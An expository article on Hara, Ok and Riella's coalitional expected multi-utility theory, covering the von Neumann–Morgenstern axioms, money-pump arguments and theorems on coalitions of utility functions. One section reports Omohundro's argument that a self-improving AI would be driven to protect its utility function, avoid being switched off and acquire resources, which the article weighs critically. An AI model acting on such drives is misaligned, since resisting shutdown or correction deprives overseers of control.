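# Hara, Ok and Riella's coalitional expected multi-utility theory

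## The case for a single utility function

Coalitional expected multi-utility theory is a theory of choice under risk. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2019) started from the best-known theorem on the subject, which derives a single utility function from four assumptions about an agent's preferences, and dropped every substantive assumption except one. They proved that utility functions can still describe the agent's preferences, with groups of functions in place of one. The result bears on the claim, made about people, firms and advanced AI systems, that an agent that does not squander what it values must act as if it were maximizing the expected value of one utility function.

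### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A coin toss for $10 is a lottery, and so is getting $10 for sure, which puts all the probability on one outcome. For any two lotteries p and q, the mixture αp + (1 − α)q is the lottery that gives p with probability α and q with probability 1 − α.

Preferences over lotteries can be defined in terms of weak preference, where p ≽ q means that the agent finds p at least as good as q. If p ≽ q holds and q ≽ p does not, the agent strictly prefers p, written p ≻ q. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. If neither holds, the agent has a preferential gap. The agent strictly prefers neither option in both of these last two cases, and the usual test for telling them apart is to add a dollar to one option. An indifferent agent will then strictly prefer the improved option, but an agent with a gap might not. For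 example, someone who cannot rank a career in law against a career in music will probably still be unable to rank them when the law firm raises its offer by a dollar.

The theorem, due to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, has four axioms. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Gustafsson defends all four and gives an everyday example of someone violating each.

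- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and is not indifferent between them, breaks it.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. A coffee drinker breaks it who cannot taste one lump of sugar against two, or two against three, but can taste one against three and likes three better.
- Independence: p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r, for every lottery r and every α above zero. Someone breaks it who takes a sure $1 million over a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but a one-in-three chance of $3 million over a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
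- Continuity: a weak preference that holds all along a converging sequence of lotteries also holds in the limit. Someone breaks it who likes two candy bars better than one but would run no risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second.

In the independence example, the second pair of gambles is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of getting nothing mixed into each, so the ranking should stay the same. In the candy example, the person prefers one bar to any gamble that offers two bars with some chance of death. As that chance shrinks towards zero, the gambles converge on two bars for certain, which the person prefers to one.

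Under the theorem, a preference relation satisfies all four axioms exactly when some function u gives each outcome x a number such that

p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

Each sum is an expected utility, which adds up the utilities of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The function u is unique apart from the choice of a zero point and a unit, as with temperature scales. According to the 2015 working version of Hara, Ok and Riella's coalitional paper, the theorem for finitely many outcomes first appeared in an appendix to the 1947 edition of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book, and Jean-Michel Grandmont recorded the general version in 1972.

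This sketch of the proof, for finitely many outcomes, uses all four axioms. It compares each outcome x with gambles that pay the best outcome b with probability t and the worst outcome w otherwise. By completeness, the agent can compare x with every such gamble. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between x and the gamble at some value of t, which we call u(x). By independence, replacing x with its matching gamble inside a larger lottery leaves the agent indifferent. Replacing every outcome of a lottery p in this way produces a gamble that pays b with probability Σ p(x)u(x) and w otherwise. By transitivity, the agent is indifferent between p and this final gamble. Since the agent prefers a higher chance of b, it ranks lotteries by that sum.

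No single utility function fits the choices of the gambler in the independence example. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, $3 million a utility of 1 and $1 million a utility of v, the first choice requires v to be greater than 1/2. But the second requires two-thirds of v to be less than 1/3, which means v must be less than 1/2.

This theorem describes agents who satisfy the axioms, but gives no reason why any agent should satisfy them. It does not apply to an agent with even one preferential gap. It also does not mention trades, losses or exploitation, and Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, objects to those who cite it as though it did. Drawing a conclusion about what real or future agents are like requires a separate argument for the axioms, traditionally the money-pump argument.

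### The money pump

Gustafsson opens with a professor negotiating a job in 1955. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, contract B an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B, and B to C, because the higher rank costs only a little salary. But the professor also prefers C to A, because $1,000 is a lot of money. The professor starts with A. The dean takes a $20 bribe to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. The professor now holds the original contract, is $60 poorer, and is willing to make the same trades again.

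This is a money pump, a series of trades, each of which the agent's preferences permit, that leaves the agent worse off by its own standards. The size of the fee hardly matters, because an agent that strictly prefers one thing to another should be willing to pay some amount, perhaps tiny, to exchange the worse for the better.

One reply is that the pump fails if the professor knows the whole schedule of offers and reasons backwards from the end. A professor holding B at the last offer will pay to swap it for A, so accepting the second swap leads to A less the bribes, which is worse than C. The professor therefore stops at C, having paid for something preferable to A.

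Gustafsson accepts this and rearranges the offers. The dean now begins by asking for $20 to go away. If the professor refuses, the dean will offer B in exchange for A, and if the professor refuses that too, C in exchange for A. At the final offer, the professor would take C over A. Foreseeing this, the professor would take B at the second offer, since B is better than C. The first decision is therefore between A less $20 and B. The professor prefers A to B by more than $20, so foresight leads the professor to pay, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

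That is a good argument against strict cycles, but as it stands, it works only against them. Neither the person with the apple and the orange nor the person with the candy bars has a cycle to exploit.

### From avoiding losses to maximizing utility

Proponents of the coherence argument hold that agents which avoid such losses must act as if they maximize a single expected utility, which requires much more than the absence of cycles. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk to AI researchers, Omohundro (2009) claimed that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule, or be open to exploitation. The talk's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and who drives in circles, wasting time and energy.

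Omohundro argued in the talk that AI is a special case. Market competition and natural selection also put irrational agents at a disadvantage, but only where a competitor is currently exploiting the irrationality. He argued that a system that can inspect and rewrite itself would consider every possible vulnerability, and would have reason to remove each one unless that took too many resources. The limit of this process is the rational agent of economics. Omohundro inferred that such a system would have drives to protect its utility function, avoid being switched off and acquire resources, which is why the argument matters to people who worry about AI.

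Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, relies on the combined weight of many results. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does strictly better. For example, paying a penny to trade mushroom pizza for pineapple, then accepting onion and finally mushroom again, is dominated by keeping the first slice. Yudkowsky extends the idea to independence with a version of Maurice Allais's puzzle. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. In Yudkowsky's version, a switch set to A plays for the certain $1 million and a switch set to B plays for the 90% chance of $5 million, but a coin toss first decides whether the game happens at all. Before the toss, these people pay a penny to move the switch from A to B. If the game goes ahead, they pay another penny to move it back,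 when they could have left it at A and kept both pennies.

Yudkowsky sees such cases as hints of a large family of theorems that lead to probabilities and utilities, and he thinks no rival to expected utility has a family like it. He grants that nothing in the essay is a proof, and names Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument for expected utility. Roughly, that theorem shows that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or does strictly worse than a rule that does. He also hedges his conclusion about AI, claiming only that if humans cannot see a powerful system wasting what it wants, it should look to them approximately like an expected utility maximizer. Work on the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms does not affect Wald's theorem, so it can weaken only part of Yudkowsky's case.

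A more cautious version of the argument is that advanced systems face some pressure to become coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) denies that such systems have to satisfy the axioms, and lists four conditions that must hold before the threat of loss would change one. The system has to detect the inconsistency, the realistic losses have to be large enough to bother with, the prospect of loss has to motivate a change in the preferences, and the system has to be able to make that change. Even when all four hold, the pressure may often be too weak to matter.

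Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, adds that the push could come from outside, through designers and training processes that reward success or through competition with more coherent agents. Grace was answering a well-known objection by the AI researcher Rohin Shah that coherence rules out no behaviour, because for any behaviour one can define a utility function that scores it highest. Grace replies that an agent's actual preferences matter as well as its behaviour. For example, an assistant program might buy a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrade to $7 for morning classes, then accept a $1 discount for coming only in the evenings. Some utility function would fit these choices, but if the program in fact prefers that its user have more money and a better membership, it has given away a dollar a week for nothing and has a reason to change. That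 reason may not be a strong one. Grace points out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

The argument still appears in recent work. Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (September 2026), an invitation to mathematicians, states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and asks why anyone should expect agents to fit it. Levine's first answer is that competition may over time favour agents that look like maximizers, because an agent with intransitive preferences pays to trade its way around a cycle. A second is that reinforcement learning, the dominant way of training AI agents, scores actions with an explicit numerical reward, though Levine warns that trained agents often do not adopt that reward as their own goal. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) verifies the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean 4 and offers it as a foundation for AI alignment, the effort to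 make AI systems act on human values and intentions. Its formal model of an aligned system includes the axioms by definition, so the computer check does not establish whether any actual system satisfies them.

Levine's only example is again a cycle. It takes much more argument to get from "cycles cost money" to "all four axioms hold", and Gustafsson makes the most careful attempt to provide it.

### Gustafsson's case, axiom by axiom

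Completeness is the hard one, because an agent with a preferential gap seems to have nothing to sell. Gustafsson's argument uses the fact that small costs leave a gap in place. Suppose an agent holds an apple, has a gap between apples and oranges, and knows that four offers are coming, each of which it will see only if it refuses the one before:

1. pay one cent and keep the apple;
2. pay two cents and keep the apple;
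3. swap the apple for an orange;
4. swap the apple for an orange and pay one cent.

At the fourth offer the agent might go either way, since a one-cent difference is not enough to give it a preference. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving it with an orange less a cent when it could have had the orange for free, and offers no chance of anything it prefers to the orange. A prudent agent therefore accepts the third offer. This makes the second offer a choice between the apple less two cents and an orange, and again the agent might go either way. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving it with the apple less two cents, with no chance of anything it prefers to the apple less one cent. So the agent accepts the first offer and pays a cent, even though it could have kept its apple for free.

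The reasoning is ingenious, but it relies on several principles that a critic might reject. The most important is that a choice should depend only on the options still open, so an agent at the fourth offer must ignore what it has already turned down.

Transitivity is easier to defend once completeness is assumed. The coffee drinker prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but is indifferent between two lumps and either of the others. Attaching a small fee to one side breaks a tie. So the drinker prefers one lump to two lumps with a one-cent fee, and prefers two lumps with a one-cent fee to three lumps with a two-cent fee. If the extra sugar is worth more than two cents, the drinker also prefers three lumps with a two-cent fee to one lump. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the drinker can be money-pumped. The argument needs completeness as a premise because it fails if the drinker neither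 prefers one option to another nor is indifferent between them.

The arguments for the other two axioms, independence and continuity, use the same premise. For independence, it excludes an agent that prefers one lottery to another but has a preferential gap between them once a third is mixed into both. For continuity, Gustafsson claims only something close to a money pump. The candy lover, holding two bars with a tiny risk of death attached, would pay the same sum to remove the risk whether it is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. This is not quite a money pump because the exploiter gives up something in return for the money, though almost nothing.

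Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms therefore depend on completeness. Without it, they still rule out strict cycles of any length and outright reversals of strict preference when an agent mixes in a third lottery, but they don't establish transitivity, full independence or continuity. They are also arguments about rationality, and Gustafsson explicitly sets aside whether anyone is likely to meet the sequences of offers they describe. A forecast about AI systems depends on such offers being likely, or on something like the conditions that AI Impacts lists.

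The arguments so far concern the reasons for accepting the axioms. Hara and colleagues ask a prior question, which is what each axiom contributes to the theorem. Melvin Hausner and James Wendel worked out in 1952 what happens without continuity. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Ok did the same for completeness in 2004, following a line of work that Robert Aumann began in 1962. Nobody had done it for transitivity, or for several axioms at once. Hara and colleagues hold independence fixed because they regard it as the defining axiom of expected utility theory. They acknowledge that it describes actual behaviour poorly, and *On The Independence Axiom* (2026) criticises it on other grounds, arguing that an agent can drop it without becoming exploitable. Hara and colleagues ask what an agent's preferences look like if it keeps independence and gives up the other axioms, and what changes as completeness,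 transitivity and continuity are restored one at a time.

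## A coalition of utility functions in place of one

Hara and colleagues call each of the agent's utility functions a self and each group of them a coalition. The agent weakly prefers p to q unless there is a coalition in which every self strictly prefers q.

In symbols, let E(u, p) stand for the expected utility of lottery p under the utility function u, and let 𝒰 be the collection of all the agent's coalitions. The coalitional representation is

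p ≽ q if and only if every coalition U in 𝒰 contains some u with E(u, p) ≥ E(u, q).

Hara and colleagues require every utility function to be continuous and bounded. Every coalition must be nonempty and convex, meaning that it contains the weighted averages of its members. Including the averages makes no difference, because if every original member assigns q the higher expected utility, so does every average.

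A board of three directors who vote by majority fits this pattern. The coalitions are the three pairs of directors (with the averages of their utility functions), and the board ranks p at least as high as q unless two or more directors strictly prefer q. In the abstract of the 2019 version, Hara and colleagues recommend the theory for decision-makers made up of several people, since such groups routinely violate transitivity.

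If every coalition has one member, each self has a veto. The agent then weakly prefers p to q exactly when all its selves do, which is the unanimity representation. Suppose the person choosing between law and music has one self that cares mostly about income and another that cares mostly about the work. The selves disagree, so the person has a preferential gap, and an extra dollar from the law firm changes neither self's ranking.

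If there is only one coalition, the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when at least one self does, and its preferences are called justifiable. When selves disagree about two options, the agent is indifferent, since each option has a supporter. This indifference can persist even when a dollar is added to one option. The dollar test for telling indifference from a gap in preferences is therefore reliable only for agents with transitive preferences.

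### Why independence is enough

Theorem 1 covers reflexive preferences, meaning that the agent finds every lottery at least as good as itself. Such preferences satisfy independence if and only if they have a coalitional representation. (Theorem numbers here are those of the September 2015 working version.)

One direction is easy. For any self u,

E(u, αp + (1 − α)r) − E(u, αq + (1 − α)r) = α[E(u, p) − E(u, q)].

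Mixing a third lottery into both p and q in the same proportion shrinks the difference in their expected utility for every self but never changes its sign. No coalition starts or stops blocking, so the agent's ranking of the two stays the same.

The other direction uses an idea from Aumann's 1962 paper. The difference p − q records how much probability each outcome gains or loses in a move from q to p. With three outcomes, we can draw these differences as arrows in a plane. Independence implies that only an arrow's direction matters. To see why, suppose r ≽ s and p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive λ. Rearranging gives p + λs = q + λr. Dividing by 1 + λ turns each side into a lottery, so p mixed with s is the same lottery as q mixed with r in the same proportions. Since r ≽ s, independence implies that this lottery is at least as good as q mixed with s. Both mixtures contain s in the same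 proportion, so p ≽ q by independence again.

An agent that satisfies independence therefore amounts to a set of approved directions. It remains to describe that set with utility functions.

1. For each pair of lotteries where r is not weakly preferred to s, form the coalition U(r, s) of all utility functions that rank s strictly above r.
2. Suppose the agent does not weakly prefer p to q. Then U(p, q) is one of the coalitions, and all its members strictly prefer q, so it blocks p, as it should.
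3. Suppose the agent does weakly prefer p to q. We must check that no coalition blocks p, so take any coalition U(r, s). The agent approves the direction p − q but not r − s, so r − s does not lie on the ray that runs from zero through p − q.
4. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary can separate a point from a closed convex set that does not contain it. Here, that means there is a continuous linear function L with L(p − q) ≥ 0 and L(r − s) < 0.
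5. Every such function, applied to lotteries, is the expected value of some utility function u. This u ranks s strictly above r, so it belongs to U(r, s). It also ranks p at least as high as q, so U(r, s) does not block p.

The proof creates a coalition for every preference the agent lacks, so the representation is partly just a record of the agent's preferences. Leonetti and Principi (2022), in *Representations of cones and applications to decision theory*, prove an abstract version of the theorem in two short paragraphs. They also cite an earlier result by Hiroki Nishimura and Ok, in which any reflexive relation on a metric space has a representation of the same form, but with arbitrary continuous functions in place of expected utilities. Independence allows each function to be an expected utility. It is still surprising that the utility functions can all be continuous when the agent's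 preferences are not, as with the person who would accept no risk of death for a second candy bar.

### Restoring the other axioms

The coalitions become more informative as the other axioms are added back, and each axiom can be stated as a condition on the directions the agent approves. A complete agent approves at least one of any two opposite directions. For a continuous agent, the set of approved directions includes its boundary. For a transitive agent, the set is convex, because an agent who approves two directions also approves their sum.

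By Theorem 2, an agent that satisfies independence has complete preferences exactly when it has a representation in which any two coalitions share a member. Suppose some coalition blocks p in favour of q. Every coalition then contains a member that strictly prefers q, so none can block q in favour of p, and the agent weakly prefers q to p. For the converse, the proof takes two of the coalitions built for Theorem 1 and uses completeness to find a member of each such that the average of these two members belongs to both coalitions.

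**Continuity.** Under Theorem 3, the coalitions can be compact sets of utility functions, and the collection of coalitions can be compact too. Roughly, a compact set includes its boundary, and finitely many of its members come close to all the rest. This guarantees that the best and worst cases exist, so one formula can express the representation:

p ≽ q if and only if min over U in 𝒰 of max over u in U of [E(u, p) − E(u, q)] ≥ 0.

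Each coalition's best case for p is the largest difference, among its selves, between the expected utility of p and that of q. The agent weakly prefers p to q if the lowest of these best cases across coalitions is at least zero, which is why the full name is "coalitional minmax expected utility representation".

If the preference is continuous and transitive, the approved directions form a convex set that includes its boundary. Any such set is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. The agent therefore approves a direction exactly when moving in it doesn't lower expected utility under any of these functions. The Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem establishes this unanimity representation.

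**Completeness and continuity.** Theorem 4 shows that if an agent satisfies every axiom except transitivity, its coalitions can be both compact and overlapping. Theorems 2 and 3 do not immediately imply this, because the compact coalitions from Theorem 3 might not overlap. Hara and colleagues proved that any two of these coalitions contain a pair of utility functions, one from each, that differ at most in their zero point and unit. They then added rescaled copies so that the coalitions share members.

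Such an agent can still have strict cycles. Suppose the three directors rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. One majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Any two of these majorities share a director, but no director belongs to all three.

By Theorem 6, an agent whose preferences are complete, continuous and satisfy independence has no cycles of strict preference if and only if its coalitions can be chosen so that they all share a utility function. If they do, any lottery the agent strictly prefers to another has a higher expected utility under that shared function, so a chain of strict preferences can't return to its start.

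To prove the converse, suppose the agent strictly prefers p₁ to q₁, p₂ to q₂, and so on, and that some mixture of the p's equals the mixture of the q's in the same proportions. Start with the mixture of p's and replace each p with its q, one at a time. By independence, the agent strictly prefers the lottery before each replacement to the lottery after it. The last lottery is the same as the first, so these preferences form a cycle. An acyclic agent's strict improvements therefore never cancel out in this way, and a hyperplane separates them all from zero. The hyperplane gives a utility function that rises with every strict preference. Adding this function to every coalition gives them all a common member.

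If the agent's preferences are quasitransitive, meaning that strict preference is transitive, one coalition is enough and the agent has justifiable preferences. Hara and colleagues state this as Theorem 5, using the equivalent axiom that an agent who strictly prefers both p and q to r also strictly prefers an even gamble between p and q to r. The proof applies Özgür Evren's unanimity theorem for strict preference, under which the agent strictly prefers q to p exactly when every self does. Because the agent's preferences are complete, it follows that the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when at least one self finds p at least as good.

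If the preference is fully transitive, the set of approved directions is convex, includes its boundary and contains at least one direction from every opposite pair. Unless the agent is indifferent between everything, the set must then be a half-space, which corresponds to a single utility function.

A transitive agent whose preferences aren't continuous needs a different kind of representation. Hausner and Wendel's theorem represents a complete, transitive agent with a list of utility functions in order of priority, each used only to break ties left by those above it. The candy lover, for example, compares the chances of survival first and counts candy bars only when those chances are equal. Hara and colleagues extended this to incomplete preferences, using several such lists that must all agree.

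| Axioms besides independence | Representation | Result | Outcome space |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any coalitions | Theorem 1 | Separable |
| Completeness | Overlapping coalitions | Theorem 2 | Separable |
| Continuity | Compact coalitions, min-max formula | Theorem 3 | Compact |
| Continuity, transitivity | One-member coalitions (unanimity) | Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok | Compact |
| Completeness, continuity | Compact, overlapping coalitions | Theorem 4 | Compact |
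| Completeness, continuity, acyclicity | Coalitions with a common member | Theorem 6 | Compact |
| Completeness, continuity, quasitransitivity | One coalition (justifiable preferences) | Theorem 5 | Compact |
| Transitivity | Several priority lists that must agree | Theorem B.1 | Any metric space |
| Completeness, transitivity | One priority list of utilities | Hausner–Wendel | Any metric space |
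| Completeness, continuity, transitivity | One utility function | Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Separable |

A space of outcomes is separable if some countable list of them comes arbitrarily close to every outcome. The set of all sums of money is separable. It is not compact, because it has no upper limit, but the sums from zero to $1 million form a compact set, as does any finite set of prizes.

### Earlier theories

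Doubts about completeness are as old as the theorem. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that it was "very dubious" whether the axiom is an appropriate idealization. Aumann thought none of the axioms described people accurately, but completeness was the only one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

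Intransitive preferences over lotteries also had a theory, skew-symmetric bilinear utility, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed from 1982. It assigns a number to each pair of lotteries instead of to each lottery, and it permits cycles only in agents that violate independence. Hara and colleagues point out that an agent in Fishburn's theory that satisfies independence is an ordinary expected utility maximizer. The two theories thus explain cycles in incompatible ways, and finding a cycle in an experiment is not by itself evidence for one over the other.

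The term "justifiable preferences" comes from a 2011 paper by Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper about choices where the agent does not know the probabilities. Their agent has one utility function and several probability distributions, and it weakly prefers one option to another if the first has at least as high an expected utility under at least one of the distributions. The disagreement is about facts, whereas in Theorem 5 it is about values. If the only uncertainty is in the lotteries themselves, Lehrer and Teper's theorem reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

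### Are the selves real?

Hara and colleagues offer the selves as an "as if" interpretation, and the mathematics gives no reason to take them more literally. Many different collections of coalitions can represent the same agent. For example, we can always add a coalition containing a utility function u and its negative, −u. For any lotteries p and q, at least one of the two functions ranks p at least as high as q, so the new coalition never blocks a preference. The agent's preferences stay the same, and the addition gives us no reason to think the agent has gained two selves with opposite desires.

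The same preferences can also be described by giving coalitions the power to approve instead of the power to veto. In this version, the agent weakly prefers p to q when at least one coalition unanimously supports p. The conversion from the first version forms one new coalition for each of the agent's weak preferences, made up of one self from every old coalition who agrees with that preference.

In their 2015 draft, Hara and colleagues showed that justifiable preferences determine their single coalition uniquely, apart from the zero point and unit of each utility function. They listed uniqueness as an open question for Theorems 1 to 4. According to Leonetti's *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022), the published version has a uniqueness result in an appendix. Leonetti and Principi proved more generally that two collections of coalitions represent the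 same agent exactly when they block the same comparisons, which leaves the membership of the coalitions largely undetermined.

A second open problem was what transitivity adds to Theorems 1 and 2, which do not assume continuity. Hara and colleagues had no conjecture. Leonetti and Principi's answer, in terms of lotteries, is that if no coalition blocks p in favour of q or q in favour of r, then none may block p in favour of r. This settles the question formally, but it nearly restates transitivity and does not give a simple description of the coalitions, such as that they overlap or share a member. Leonetti and Principi also partly answered a third question, about choices where the agent does not know the probabilities. The draft lists one more problem, how Theorems 5 and 6 change if the agent has preferential gaps.

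### Larger sets of outcomes

Leonetti extended Theorem 1 to any set of outcomes, even one with no notion of distance between outcomes, provided that each lottery has only finitely many possible outcomes. The utility functions may then be unbounded. Alternatively, we can choose them so that each is zero at all but finitely many outcomes, which is another reason not to read them as an agent's hidden values.

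The unanimity theorem depends more on its assumptions. Leonetti proved that a version of it holds for these simple lotteries when the set of outcomes is countable but fails when it is uncountable. In the uncountable case, some transitive preferences satisfy independence and a form of continuity but cannot be represented by unanimity among any set of utility functions. The Dubra–Maccheroni–Ok theorem still holds because it assumes a stronger form of continuity.

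McCarthy and colleagues found a similar limit when they assumed continuity only along the straight line between two lotteries. They restored the unanimity representation by adding an axiom called countable domination. Roughly, it requires a countable list of the agent's preferences such that every other preference is at most finitely many times stronger than some preference on the list.

### Objections to independence

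All of these theorems assume independence, which many people violate in choices like Allais's. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023) raises a different objection, which concerns agents with preferential gaps. Negative dominance is the axiom that if an agent strictly prefers lottery f to lottery g, it strictly prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g.

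Lederman's example is a consumer who wants more apples and more oranges but has no preferences about trading one for the other. One possible trade, (4, −2), gains four apples and loses two oranges. Another, (−2, 4), loses two apples and gains four oranges. The consumer has a gap between each trade and the status quo, (0, 0). A coin toss between the two trades yields, on average, an extra apple and an extra orange. But the toss will result in one trade or the other, and the consumer prefers neither to the status quo. By negative dominance, the consumer does not strictly prefer the toss to the status quo.

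Independence leads to the opposite conclusion if the consumer is transitive and also values any gamble that involves only one fruit at its average.

1. An even gamble between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) is as good as (0, 0), and so is an even gamble between (0, 4) and (0, −4). By independence, an equal chance of all four is also as good as (0, 0).
2. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4), and (0, −4) to (4, −4). The consumer now strictly prefers the four-way gamble to (0, 0).
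3. The outcomes (−4, 4) and (0, 4) differ only in apples, so an even gamble between them is as good as (−2, 4). Similarly, an even gamble between (4, 0) and (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
4. By independence, the four-way gamble is as good as the coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). So the consumer strictly prefers the toss to (0, 0).

Lederman shows that the conflict persists even when the consumer can rank many trades, as long as suitable gaps remain in both directions. Lederman takes this as a reason to explore theories without independence. He proves that one such theory is consistent but has not found a simple utility formula for it. These violations of independence also need a new justification. The usual explanation of Allais's cases is that people care about how secure a lottery is, and Lederman does not see how that could apply here.

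A defender of independence can reply that the selves explain why the consumer prefers the toss. A different self opposes each trade, but every self expects to gain from the toss. Another option is to drop the assumption about one-fruit gambles. Lederman proves that the unanimity representation is compatible with negative dominance if the selves include every utility function that never falls as apples or oranges increase. But the consumer is then no longer indifferent between a one-fruit gamble and its average.

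Completeness does not remove the problem if transitivity is missing. Suppose one project is worth 10 to the first director and −1 to each of the others, and a second project is worth 10 to the second director and −1 to each of the others. The board would rather do nothing than carry out either project. But it votes for a coin toss between them, because the toss is worth 4.5 to each of the first two directors.

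## What such an agent can and cannot choose

The theorems describe a large family of agents, and three small ones show how differently its members behave. The first two are made up for illustration. They choose among lotteries over three outcomes, x, y and z, and have three selves with these utilities:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First self | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second self | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third self | 1 | 0 | 2 |

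### A cycle that randomizing cannot break

Suppose any two selves form a coalition. The selves' rankings follow the same pattern as the three directors', so this majority agent's preferences also form a cycle. It strictly prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Its preferences satisfy every axiom except transitivity.

Whichever of the three outcomes the agent picks, it will strictly prefer another. In Fishburn's theory, a lottery over the outcomes would solve this problem, as random play does in rock-paper-scissors. Hara and colleagues cite a 1986 theorem of Fishburn and Robert Rosenthal that guarantees an equilibrium in any finite game between agents that fit Fishburn's theory. Choosing alone is a game with one player, so such an agent always has a best lottery.

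For every lottery over x, y and z, there is another that the majority agent strictly prefers. Every lottery gives some probability to at least one of the three outcomes. If it gives some to z, moving that probability to y produces a strictly preferred lottery, by independence, because the agent strictly prefers y to z. Moving probability from y to x, or from x to z, is an improvement for the same reason.

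A formula from Hara and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. If P is a closed, convex set of lotteries, the best members of P are

⋂ over U in 𝒰 of ⋃ over u in U of argmax over p in P of E(u, p).

A lottery is best if, in every coalition, it maximizes the expected utility of at least one member, counting weighted averages of the coalition's members as members too. Hara, Ok and Riella state this result for acyclic agents, but the derivation requires only completeness.

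Averaging the first two selves, with weight a on the first, gives x, y and z utilities of 2a, 2 − a and 1 − a. Outcome z is always worse than y. Outcome x is best when a is above 2/3, y is best when a is below it, and the two tie at 2/3. This coalition therefore accepts exactly the lotteries that give z no probability. By symmetry, the second and third selves accept only lotteries that give x no probability, and the first and third accept only lotteries that give y no probability. No lottery satisfies all three coalitions.

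### One self in every coalition

If the coalition of the second and third selves is removed, the agent resembles a board that can reject an option only if the chair (the first self) and at least one other director prefer the alternative. The agent still strictly prefers x to y and y to z. But it is now indifferent between x and z, because the first self blocks z from beating x and neither of the other selves supports x over z.

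This veto agent is not quasitransitive, because two strict preferences in a row lead to a tie. But it is acyclic, because the first self belongs to both coalitions. Its best lottery is x for certain, since one coalition rules out any chance of z and the other rules out any chance of y.

Whenever the veto agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, the first self does too. Theorem 6 guarantees such a utility function u for every agent whose preferences are complete, continuous and acyclic and satisfy independence:

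p ≻ q implies E(u, p) > E(u, q).

An agent of this kind could maximize u, and it would then never choose an option when it strictly preferred another one on offer. In this limited sense, it can act as an expected utility maximizer without having transitive preferences.

The converse does not hold. The first self gives x a utility of 2 and z a utility of 0, yet the veto agent is indifferent between them and may well choose z. No other function would do better, because the first self's function is the only one, apart from the choice of zero point and unit, that agrees with all of this agent's strict preferences.

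These ties can cost the agent money. Suppose the veto agent holds x and swaps it for z, which its indifference permits. It will then pay a little to exchange z for y, and a little more to exchange y for x. It now holds x again but has lost the two payments. Acyclicity rules out money pumps in which the agent strictly prefers every trade, but not this one.

### The same selves, with a tie or a gap

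The third agent comes from Hara and colleagues. It chooses among lotteries over amounts from 0 to 1 and has two selves, with utilities u(t) = t and v(t) = t². The second self likes risk, as its expected utilities for these three options show:

| Option | First self | Second self |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for sure | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 0.55 for sure | 0.55 | 0.3025 |
| A fair coin toss between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

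Both selves prefer 0.6 to 0.55, but they disagree about how either amount compares with the toss. If the agent needs only one self's support, as under justifiable preferences, it is indifferent between the toss and 0.6, and between the toss and 0.55. If it needs both, as under unanimity, it has a preferential gap in each case. (The original example has 0.5 in place of 0.55. The first self rates that amount exactly as high as the toss, so the unanimity agent would prefer the toss.)

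The two versions of the agent are hard to tell apart by their choices here. Neither would take 0.55 when 0.6 is available, and either might take the toss. But they violate different axioms. The unanimity version is transitive but incomplete. The justifiable version is complete but intransitive, since it finds 0.55 at least as good as the toss and the toss at least as good as 0.6, but not 0.55 at least as good as 0.6.

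Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, found a similar opposition for agents whose selves disagree about probabilities. They use two tests for whether f is at least as good as g. f passes the first if some group of beliefs unanimously supports it, and the second if every group contains at least one belief that does. A complete agent can be described as accepting f when it passes either test, and an agent that satisfies a weak form of transitivity as requiring both. This weak form applies only to chains from one sure prospect to another through an uncertain one. The justifiable agent violates it with 0.55, the toss and 0.6.

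### Best options

If one utility function belongs to all of an agent's coalitions, the agent is easy to analyse, because many proofs can use that function in place of the agent's preferences. Hara and colleagues use this to show that if the set of outcomes is compact, any nonempty closed set of lotteries has a best member that is not a mixture of other lotteries in the set (an extreme point).

The proof takes the common member u and an extreme point p\* of the set at which E(u, p) is highest. Such a point exists because expected utility is linear and continuous in the probabilities. If the agent strictly preferred another lottery in the set to p\*, that lottery would have a higher expected utility under u, which is impossible because p\* has the highest.

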